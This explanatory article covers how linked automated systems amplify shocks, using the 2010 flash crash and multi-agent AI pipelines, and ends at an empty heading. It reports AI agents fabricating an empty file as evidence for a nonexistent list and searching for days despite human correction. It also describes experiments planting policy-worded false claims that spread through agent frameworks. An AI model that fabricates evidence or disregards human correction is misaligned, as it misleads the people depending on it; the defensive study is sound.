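# When Coupled Automated Decision Systems Amplify a Shock Instead of Absorbing It

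## How linked automated decisions make a disturbance grow

A decision system is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include programs that trade shares, cloud software that starts and stops servers, protection software that disconnects an overloaded power line, and AI agents that send emails or edit files. These systems rarely run alone. For example, one trading program's order moves the price that another program reads, and one AI agent's summary becomes the next agent's instructions. An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents that use each other's outputs and can act through software tools.

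A shock is a disturbance from outside a chain of automated decision systems, or an error within it, that the systems then react to. Their reactions usually absorb the shock, but sometimes they enlarge it, and the failure spreads because each affected part disturbs the next. Engineers call this a cascade. Software can go through many rounds of reaction in a second. People are slower, since their response time runs from the start of a fault until somebody has noticed it, understood it and acted effectively. Anyone who designs, runs or audits such a chain therefore has to work out beforehand whether it will amplify a shock, and where limits and pauses would give a person enough time to intervene effectively.

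### Tight and loose coupling

Coupling describes how much one system's actions change what another does, and how little time or slack separates them. Slack is spare time, capacity or stock that lets a system absorb a disturbance without passing it on, such as an extra half hour between two flights of the same aircraft.

The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the distinction between tight and loose coupling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* contrasts the two roughly as follows.

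| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Methods | One way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Slack | Little, in supplies, equipment or staff | Available |
| Buffers and substitutes | Only those that designers built in | Others turn up by chance |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings down others. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, delay a mistaken decision or let students take courses in another order. *Book Review*, a set of Ohio University course notes on Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, adds that coupling counts as tight only when effects arrive quickly on the scale of human thinking. By that standard, a chain of programs that act on each other's outputs without pausing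 is tightly coupled for the people watching it, even if it is slow for a computer.

Perrow's larger claim is about systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, meaning that small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, four failures combined. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four on its own. Perrow concluded that such accidents are rare but inevitable, and that society should abandon or radically redesign some of the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

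Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call that conclusion too pessimistic. They say the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy (backup parts and extra safety devices), which does add complexity, but designers can also remove links. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, restricted the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow makes a similar point about separation rules in the air, and he also recommends decoupling where possible. He concedes that the computer failures of the year 2000 stayed isolated, partly because of enormous repair work and partly because the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. The two sides agree that designers can loosen coupling and disagree mostly about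 whether accidents are inevitable.

### Loop gain

Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its own input through other systems. Loop gain, written k here, is how much further change one unit of change causes after one trip around the loop.

Suppose a program sells 100 shares, and the lower price leads other programs to sell 80 more. The loop gain is 0.8. If it stays at 0.8, those 80 sales lead to 64 more, then about 51, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, yet the total comes to 500. For any k between −1 and 1 the sum is

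1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If S is the total, multiplying it by k gives every term except the first, so S − kS = 1.

A gain of 0.5 multiplies a shock by 2, a gain of 0.8 by 5 and a gain of 0.95 by 20. Raising the gain by less than a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.95, therefore makes the total effect four times as large. The effect also takes more rounds to build up at a higher gain. A loop with a gain of 0.5 produces nine tenths of its total effect within four rounds, counting the original shock as the first. At 0.8 that takes 11 rounds, and at 0.95 it takes 45. If each round lasts a tenth of a second, 45 rounds take 4.5 seconds.

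Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same formula for the climate. (Roe calls k the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the multiplier 1/(1 − k), so "gain" may mean different quantities in different sources.) Roe points out that positive feedback with k below 1 enlarges the response without running away. When k is 1 or more, growth continues until some process outside the model stops it, which in an automated chain might be an empty account or a crashed server. Roe also shows that loops compound. If one feedback multiplies a response by 1.5 and another multiplies it by 2, together they multiply it by 6, because each acts on the extra change that the other produces. Two teams could therefore each test a loop, find its amplification tolerable, and then connect the loops into a system that amplifies far more.

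The same arithmetic applies to events that trigger other events. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a model of this type to price changes in a heavily traded US share-index future between 1998 and 2010. They estimated that outside information accounted for 70% of the price changes in 1998 and for less than 30% from 2007. By the same formula, each externally caused price change produced a total of about 1.4 changes, including itself, in 1998 and more than 3.3 from 2007. The exact figures need caution because, as *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) argues, any such measure must account for the time scale, and real markets are plausibly more complicated than the model.

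Whether a disturbance grows also depends on chance. In Filimonov and Sornette's model, a burst of events always dies out if each event triggers one further event or fewer on average. If the average is above one, the burst may grow explosively or still die out. A chain with a dangerous loop gain can therefore come through several shocks unharmed, so a record without crises is weak evidence that the gain is low.

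### Corrections that overshoot

Feedback that pushes back against a disturbance has a negative loop gain. A loop gain of −0.5 shrinks a shock to two thirds of its size, but a system that corrects disturbances is not always safe.

Corrections can make an error grow even when each one is in the right direction. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, the water is one degree too hot, so the bather turns the tap. Nothing changes for several seconds, so the bather turns it further, and the water then arrives 1.2 degrees too cold. If every correction overshoots in the same proportion, the error runs 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07, and after ten corrections it is about six times its original size. The bather turns the tap too far each time because the delay hides the effect of the earlier turns.

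Software that manages computing capacity can follow the same pattern. It orders servers when load is high, but they take minutes to start. The load still looks high in the meantime, so the software orders more, and later it removes too many. Making the software react faster worsens the problem unless the measurements get faster too.

The formula 1/(1 − k) describes only the balance a system would eventually reach, so it can't show whether the system will get there. One of Roe's climate examples has a feedback factor of −4, and the formula correctly gives a multiplier of 0.2 for the climate's new balance. For a gain of −1.2, it gives about 0.45, which looks like healthy damping. But a loop that corrects in delayed steps settles only if its gain lies between −1 and 1. An auditor therefore needs to know the size and direction of each correction and the age of the information behind it.

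### Three routes to amplification

A feedback loop enlarges a shock by sending it through the same system again. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound, and the loudspeaker plays that sound back even louder. This repeats until the sound becomes a howl.

A false belief can start such a loop among AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file then took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days,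 although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and stopped only when a person stepped in.

In **a synchronised response**, many systems take the same action at the same time because they share data, models or rules. This can happen without a loop. When a televised football match reaches half-time, thousands of viewers switch on their kettles and electricity demand jumps, though no viewer is reacting to any other. Reid and colleagues describe the equivalent among AI agents as a surge, such as a run or a mass withdrawal, that damages the system all the agents depend on. Testing one agent by itself will not reveal the problem, since its action may be reasonable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that a system can behave badly even when each of its components behaves well.

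A **backlog**, meaning work that has arrived but has not been done, can create more work. Patients who cannot get through to a clinic hang up, redial and then send an email, so the staff have three contacts to handle instead of one. Software can add to a backlog in the same way by retrying requests. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving AI agents access to tools, lists repeated retries as one way a runaway agent can overload a service.

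Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 900. For one minute it receives 1,200, and 200 go unanswered. If every unanswered request leads to three retries, the next minute brings 1,500 requests and the minute after that 2,400, even though the original surge has ended. Removing the cause of a backlog does not necessarily end it, so operators may have to discard work or block retries before the service can recover.

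Real failures often combine these mechanisms, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a sudden fall in US share-index futures spread to other markets.

### Why engineers couple systems anyway

Coupling can make systems faster and more efficient. Perrow accepts that the most economical operation and the highest throughput may require it, and cites Canadian nuclear reactors that are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Links between systems also absorb shocks. When one power station fails, neighbouring stations can raise their output, and a hospital that runs short can borrow from another. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) lists scale, fault tolerance and smooth adaptation as reasons for spreading control across many agents, in uses from traffic signals to electricity grids. In the terms used above, these links have a modest negative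 loop gain, and removing them would make the systems work less well in ordinary conditions.

It is less clear how much of a disturbance a chain of AI agents absorbs. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent plans, another executes and a third criticises. A flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Adding a reviewing agent therefore does not guarantee that the chain will dampen errors.

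Dulac and colleagues think simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of function and efficiency. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how bad a rare failure could be, and they consider this partly a moral and political judgement that engineers cannot make alone.

### Four controls

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take, or how much value it may commit, in a given time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives each agent a budget for tool calls and spending and limits how many changes it may make in a time window.

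A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or restricts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In the same design, the circuit breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. A person then takes over the incident.

A kill switch lets a person or a monitoring system stop a decision system immediately. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) instead uses the term for a mechanism that trips when a model's internal confidence falls below a threshold, which is similar to a circuit breaker.

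An interrupt point is a place in a chain where an action can wait until it passes a check or a person approves it. The finance paper proposes one for agents that authorise refunds or change credit limits, with any action above a set ceiling going to a human approver. The check can also be automatic. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest that a planning agent should accept another model's output only if it passes robustness tests, and that very uncertain outputs should go to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between approval before each consequential action, review afterwards, and escalation only when a risk signal appears. Run-time approval is already common in products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that offer it.

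An interrupt point, where actions wait for a reviewer's approval, puts slack back into a tightly coupled chain, but the waiting actions form a backlog. When there are too many requests, reviewers trust the system too readily and approve one after another without really looking, which Reid and colleagues call "oversight saturation."

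## Reading the record of a failure: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen minutes. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped about 1,000 points, and no news could explain either the fall or the rebound. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that anyone who looked only at that day's opening and closing prices would not know the crash had happened.

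Staff from two US regulators investigated the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September. Researchers, the exchange and prosecutors have since argued over parts of that account. Their arguments are unusually well documented because exchanges log orders and trades to a fraction of a second.

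### The market and its buffers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors who own shares can hedge by selling E-minis, since they gain on the futures if their shares fall. The contract trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago exchange operator CME, and its price tends to move before share prices do.

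Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. Market makers fill the gap by buying from people who want to sell now and selling to people who want to buy a little later. High-frequency traders do much the same with very fast programs. Both can absorb temporary imbalances between buying and selling, but only small ones. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) identifies the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little at any time. It classes the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. The 16 accounted for 34% of E-mini trading in the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group had a duty to keep buying when prices fell.

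### From 2:32 to 3:08

Bad economic news from Europe had made prices jumpy all day, and buyers had become scarce by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as large but basically unremarkable for a firm that had made similar trades for decades. The order still produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

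The company used a program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. At first, high-frequency traders, market makers and investors who meant to keep the contracts bought some of them. Arbitrageurs, who buy where prices are low and sell a near-equivalent where they are higher, also bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades kept prices in line and spread the selling from Chicago to the share market.

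From about 2:41 the high-frequency traders were selling too. They sold roughly 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, competing with the fund for the few remaining buyers. They also traded rapidly with one another, known in the literature as a "hot potato" effect. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster in response. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff as noting that longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed what the program had already sold.

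The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before 2:45:28. By then the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program had been selling about 2,600 contracts a minute on average, so it alone could have used up those orders in less than half a minute. At 2:45:28 CME's system paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb.

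Many individual shares were still falling. Stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level, now went into a market with hardly any buyers. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Such prices came from "stub quotes", placeholder orders that traders post at absurd prices without expecting anyone to accept them. Once the genuine orders had gone, the stub quotes were the best prices left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were back near where they had started.

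### Why 9% of volume was no brake

A limit of 9% is cautious in a calm market. The rule treats high volume as a sign that many people are willing to buy. But volume counts every trade, so one contract that passes through four traders in a minute adds four to the total, even though only the last trader may want to keep it.

Suppose investors other than the fund bring 10,000 contracts a minute to the market. The table shows how much the 9% rule lets the fund sell as those contracts change hands more often.

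| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute | Permitted sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 83 minutes |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 42 minutes |
| 4 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 21 minutes |
| 8 | 80,000 | 7,200 | 10 minutes |

When resale quadruples the trading volume, a selling limit set as a share of volume quadruples too, even though no new buyers have arrived. A fixed limit of 900 contracts a minute would not have risen with volume.

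The program's own sales also raise its later allowance. If each contract it sells changes hands four times within a minute, those trades raise the next minute's allowance by 4 × 0.09, or 0.36 of a contract. The loop gain is therefore 0.36, and each contract sold leads to about 1.6 contracts sold in total, including the first. With eight changes of hands, the gain is 0.72 and the total is about 3.6. The gain would reach 1 at a little over eleven changes of hands, and the allowance would then keep growing until the fund had nothing left to sell.

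The real sale took about 19 minutes. Selling at 9% of volume required the market to trade roughly 830,000 contracts in that time, about 15% of the day's total. In his lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle notes that the fund sold quickly compared with other sales of similar size. He attributes the speed to the 9% rule combined with hot-potato volume, and thinks it probably deepened the temporary fall in price.

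*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) gives some support for the effect of speed. It compares five crashes with the price falls that a general model of markets predicts. Prices fell further than predicted in the 2010 crash and in a brief crash in 1987, and both times the selling was rapid. In 1929 they fell less than predicted, which Kyle and Obizhaeva attribute to slower selling and less closely connected markets. Five cases are too few to separate those two explanations, but either one is a reason for looser coupling.

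The same flaw can occur outside finance. For example, a designer might limit each AI agent in a pipeline to a tenth of the total message traffic. If the agents begin sending one another repeated queries, the total grows and each agent's limit rises with it. A reviewer who sees a limit stated as a percentage should check whether the activity it is meant to restrain can raise the total.

### What the five-second pause did

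CME's safeguard, Stop Logic, interrupts chains of stop orders, in which one forced sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. It paused E-mini trading when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6% at that afternoon's low. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. CME then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day, which set a single starting price from all the waiting orders.

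During the pause, buy orders could build up without anyone selling into them. In continuous trading, each new buy order meets the next sale almost at once, so a thin order book stays thin while selling is heavy. CME Group said in a statement on 1 October 2010 that the pause let traders supply the missing buy orders and so started the rally.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in around six minutes, finishing at 2:51. It was now selling roughly 7,000 a minute, more than twice its earlier average, yet the price rose. The fund's heavy selling therefore pushed the market down while few others were buying, but not once buyers had returned.

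It is harder to show that the pause brought them back. The recovery began within seconds of it and a plausible mechanism links the two, but nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause. A drop of several percent with no bad news might have attracted bargain hunters anyway.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a rival explanation in the data. Reports of trades in SPY were reaching the public feed later and later, so anyone relying on that feed saw increasingly old prices. The delay began to grow at about the time the crash started. Once it reached 90 seconds, the rules at the time required the trades to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. A cautious trader might well stop buying when prices look unreliable and return when the problem becomes visible. The delay may equally have been a by-product of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary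 and leave open the possibility that the pause was necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

The pause also covered only one market. In a separate account of the day, CME Group lists Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture as large companies whose shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in all three, but orders then went to other venues that may have had even fewer buyers. Accenture fell to one cent about three minutes after the exchange slowed trading in its shares. Pausing or slowing trading in one market can therefore shift selling to others, and regulators later introduced halts that apply to a share on every exchange at once.

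Five seconds is also hardly long enough for a person to respond, so if the pause worked, it probably did so mainly by letting other programs place orders. The pause is evidence that interrupting a loop can help, but we can learn little from it about how long people need to make a useful decision.

### The dispute over causes

The staff treated the fund's sale as the trigger, and the thin market and nervous traders as the reason it did so much damage. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, summed up their findings as "there was no one culprit" in *Crash Cart* (2010).

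CME defended its customer by pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, that other traders did not know the total size of the order, and that the fund made under 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. CME had an interest in defending the fund, since the crash started in CME's market. Its figures are useful, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The program worked from the previous minute's volume, so if trading jumped by 80% in a minute, 9% of the old figure would be only 5% of the new one. And when high-frequency traders resold the fund's contracts to one another, each resale counted as somebody else's sale. This hot-potato trading raised total volume, which made the fund's share look smaller and also increased the number of contracts its program was allowed to sell.

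Nanex, a market-data firm, went further than CME. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises Nanex's analysis as finding that the fund's program never took liquidity (it only posted offers for others to accept) and sold mostly after the low. The staff's figures fit this timing. But the finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data, found that about half its orders were market orders, which take liquidity by executing at once at the best price available.

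High-frequency traders were also suspected. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved unusually. They measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three days before the crash, then checked whether that pattern changed while prices were falling on 6 May. The market makers' pattern clearly changed. For the high-frequency traders, only one of the many coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount, and a joint test showed no convincing change.

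Even before the crash, high-frequency traders were quick to take the last of the buying at one price and then trade at the next. In the three days before it, they made 34% of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting buy order, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. This did little harm while other buyers stood ready, but on 6 May most of them had gone. Kyle's slides conclude that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, although their selling made it worse.

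A test that finds no significant change does not prove there was none, and Kirilenko and colleagues say that their regressions do not establish causes. Still, their result should worry anyone who audits automated systems by looking for malfunctions, because an auditor who compared these programs with their own past behaviour would have passed them. CME also reported that its controls had operated as designed.

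Menkveld and Yueshen's paper on highly fragmented markets, *The Flash Crash* (2019), argues that arbitrage between markets broke down before the price collapsed. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in Chicago to buyers of SPY and of individual shares. Without that connection, the fund had to rely on whoever was buying E-minis. Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, says that when the gap was widest, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. It puts the extra cost to the fund, which had been blamed for the crash, at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

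According to the staff, arbitrage spread the shock, while Menkveld and Yueshen blame a lack of arbitrage. Both may be right, if arbitrageurs passed the early selling into the share market and then stopped, leaving the later selling concentrated in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive".

*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an empirical study estimating that 95% of trading at the height of the crash was a reaction to other trading. If k is that share, the formula 1/(1 − k) implies that each trade with an outside cause led to about 20 trades in all. Such estimates depend heavily on the time scale, but if this one is even roughly right, finding a single guilty trader would explain only a small part of the activity.

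In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which is placing large orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini order book and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost none of them traded. Sarao later admitted the conduct. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts these orders at $170 million to over $200 million on the day of the crash, or 20–29% of sell orders in the book. The court found that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

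That does not amount to causing the crash. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steep fall and five minutes before the low. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the whole order book, tested whether imbalances so far from the current price predict later price changes, and found little or no relationship. They think the crash would very likely have happened without him, and that he could not have foreseen it. They can't rule out that some programs were monitoring such imbalances and withdrew in response, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how the programs used the information.

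Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors had asked that he serve no more time in prison (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). His conviction does not establish how much his orders moved the market.

Overall, the evidence favours the staff's explanation. Aldrich and colleagues, who had more detailed order data, also found that the fund's sale and the state of the market were enough to account for the crash, and they reproduced a crash under similar conditions in a simulation. Their work shows that the explanation is possible and fits the data, though other explanations could also fit.

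### Questions to ask of any such record

Much of the argument over 6 May comes from people answering different questions. Someone reading the record of another failure can avoid this by answering each question separately.

| Question | Best answer for 6 May 2010 | What to look for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What was the trigger? | Probably the fund's sale | Earlier occasions when the same action did no harm, and what was different then |
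| Which signal misled the systems? | Trading volume, which the program treated as a sign of willing buyers | Measures that the systems' own activity can change, and data that arrived late |
| What joined the systems? | Arbitrage, and orders that moved between exchanges | Shared inputs, and the routes that work takes when one path closes |
| Who withdrew? | Some market makers, and most of the buyers in the order book | Parts that slowed, refused work or went silent |
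| What stopped it? | Returning buyers, perhaps because of the pause | Whatever changed just before the recovery, and whether the trigger was still active |

Withdrawal is the easiest of these to miss, because a log of completed actions has no entry for what a system declined to do. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account made each trade but could not see orders that never traded, while Aldrich and colleagues could see the orders but not who had placed them. The clocks also differed. CME's documents give the low as 13:45:28 Chicago time, which was 14:45:28 in New York.

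Operators of an agent pipeline can spare their investigators this trouble by deciding in advance what to record. They need to record which agent took each action, what information it had at the time, how old that information was, and which attempts it abandoned or another system refused. They should timestamp all of these records from the same clock.

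## Estimating whether a chain will amplify an error

Investigators of the flash crash worked backwards from logs, but operators can also roughly estimate beforehand whether a chain will amplify an error. They need a map of which systems read which outputs, and they need to measure how often a system passes an error on and how often a system that has taken up an error later drops it.

### Mapping the chain

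*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary manufacturer that plans its supply chain with four AI agents. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K units". The procurement agent then places rush orders for ten times the material needed, the production agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses to match.

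The production agent receives both the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on their way. These look like two independent reasons to expect high demand, but the materials are coming only because of the forecast. A map makes that easier to spot. To draw one:

1. List every system that can change what another system does, including tools, scheduled jobs and people who forward or approve work.
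2. Draw an arrow from each system to every system that reads its output. Message logs are a better guide than design documents, which may leave out links that developers added later.
3. Mark whatever several systems share, such as an AI model, a file store or a budget.
4. Mark any arrow that leads back to an earlier system, and any job that only one system can do.
5. For each arrow, estimate how often an error crosses it. For each system, estimate how often it drops an error it has already taken up.

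The last step usually requires an experiment in which testers run the same task with and without a planted error. They also need a rule for deciding whether an agent has adopted the error, because an agent may repeat a false claim only to reject it, or rely on the claim without stating it. A sensible rule is to count an agent if its output asserts the claim or would not hold without it.

Small experiments give only rough rates. If an agent takes up the planted error in 26 of 40 runs, the measured rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The number of agents affected is also a poor measure of the damage. For the supply chain, Reid and colleagues suggest adding up what the single misread number would cost in materials, overtime and shipping, and timing how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to it.

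### When a small error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim much like an infection. In each round, an agent may pick up the claim from any agent whose output it reads. The chance that one such contact succeeds is β. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ per round, whether through its own correction or an outside check. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i relies on the claim now, the probability for the next round is

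(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The term before the plus sign covers an agent that already relied on the claim and keeps it. The rest covers an agent that picks the claim up from at least one other agent.

While few agents rely on the claim, the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. The number of affected agents then changes by roughly the same factor each round:

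growth factor = 1 − δ + β × ρ(A)

The error therefore grows at first if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ.

A is the map written as a table, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how densely the agents are linked in loops. Over many steps, the number of routes an error could take through the map grows by an average factor of ρ(A) per step. If five agents all read one another, every route can continue to four agents, so ρ(A) is 4. If a hub has two-way links with four workers, a route can go from the hub to any of the four, but from a worker only back to the hub. The number of routes grows fourfold every two steps, or twofold per step on average, so ρ(A) is 2.

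If β is 0.67 for this hub and its workers, and nobody corrects anything, the growth factor is 1 + 0.67 × 2, or about 2.34. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the factor is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the error dies out. It still takes about seven rounds to halve, and agents may act on it in the meantime.

The factor is an average over several rounds, so the first round can be quite different. With β at 0.67, an error that starts at the hub reaches an average of 2.7 of the four workers in the first round, while one that starts with a worker can reach only the hub.

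Better correction alone could not make this hub safe, because β × ρ(A) is 1.34 and δ, as a probability, cannot exceed 1. The designer would have to make the agents less likely to accept claims, or remove links.

### Tests on six agent frameworks

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout. The table adds ρ(A) and the growth factor, calculated from their wiring and fitted values.

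| Layout of five agents | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Growth factor | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with two-way links to four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |

The model's curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points on an averaged curve. The near-zero values of δ are also a poor guide to real mistakes, because an agent has no reason to correct a meaningless codeword.

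Xie and colleagues then tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent eventually relied on it, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

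In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks built around a hub, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, while an error planted in a worker reached only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. An operator who can't check everything should therefore start with the hub.

The wording of the error mattered too. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim into the agents' messages, it rarely corrupted the final result. MetaGPT was the main exception, with 47% of results corrupted on one set of tasks. When they presented the claim as company policy, it corrupted 85–100% of results in every framework except CrewAI, where it corrupted 32–52%. β therefore depends on how the error is worded as well as how the agents are connected, and a tester who plants only bare false claims will underestimate it.

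CrewAI also shows that the growth test is a poor guide to the eventual damage. In the attacks that disguised the claim as policy or an urgent security fix, the fitted β was 0.22 and δ was 0.02. With a manager and three workers, β × ρ(A) is about 0.38, far above δ, so the error should grow. It corrupted 42% of the final results. In LangGraph, which has the same hub layout and also passed the threshold, the figure was over 99%.

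### What the safeguard achieved

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender with the evidence. The operator chooses how it handles the rest. The fast setting forwards them with a warning label, the balanced setting checks those from hubs, and the strict setting checks them all.

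The table compares these settings with asking each agent to review its own messages. Costs are per usable, error-free result. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Protection | Runs whose final result avoided the error | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
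| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The fast setting provided most of the benefit. Strict checking used nearly three times as many tokens to gain another five percentage points. These figures are averages, and in LangGraph the fast setting stopped only 58% of errors presented as company policy. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so the safeguard may do worse where no reliable reference exists.

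The safeguard depended on blocking bad claims. When the researchers left its checks running but stopped it from holding back or returning those claims, only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% with no protection. Two rival safeguards kept the error out of more than three quarters of final results, but they did so mostly by disrupting the work, and fewer than one run in six produced a usable, error-free result.

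The fitted values suggest that the safeguard slowed the error's growth but did not stop it. In LangGraph, strict checking cut the growth factor from 1.65 to 1.07, and the share of agents affected at the end fell from 80% to 4%. Over five rounds, a factor of 1.65 multiplies a rare error by about 12, and a factor of 1.07 multiplies it by about 1.4. Because a rare error still grows at any factor above 1, a safeguard that holds it down during a short task could fail in a pipeline that runs for weeks. An auditor should therefore check how many rounds the system will run as well as whether the factor exceeds 1.

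### The blind spot: one-way chains

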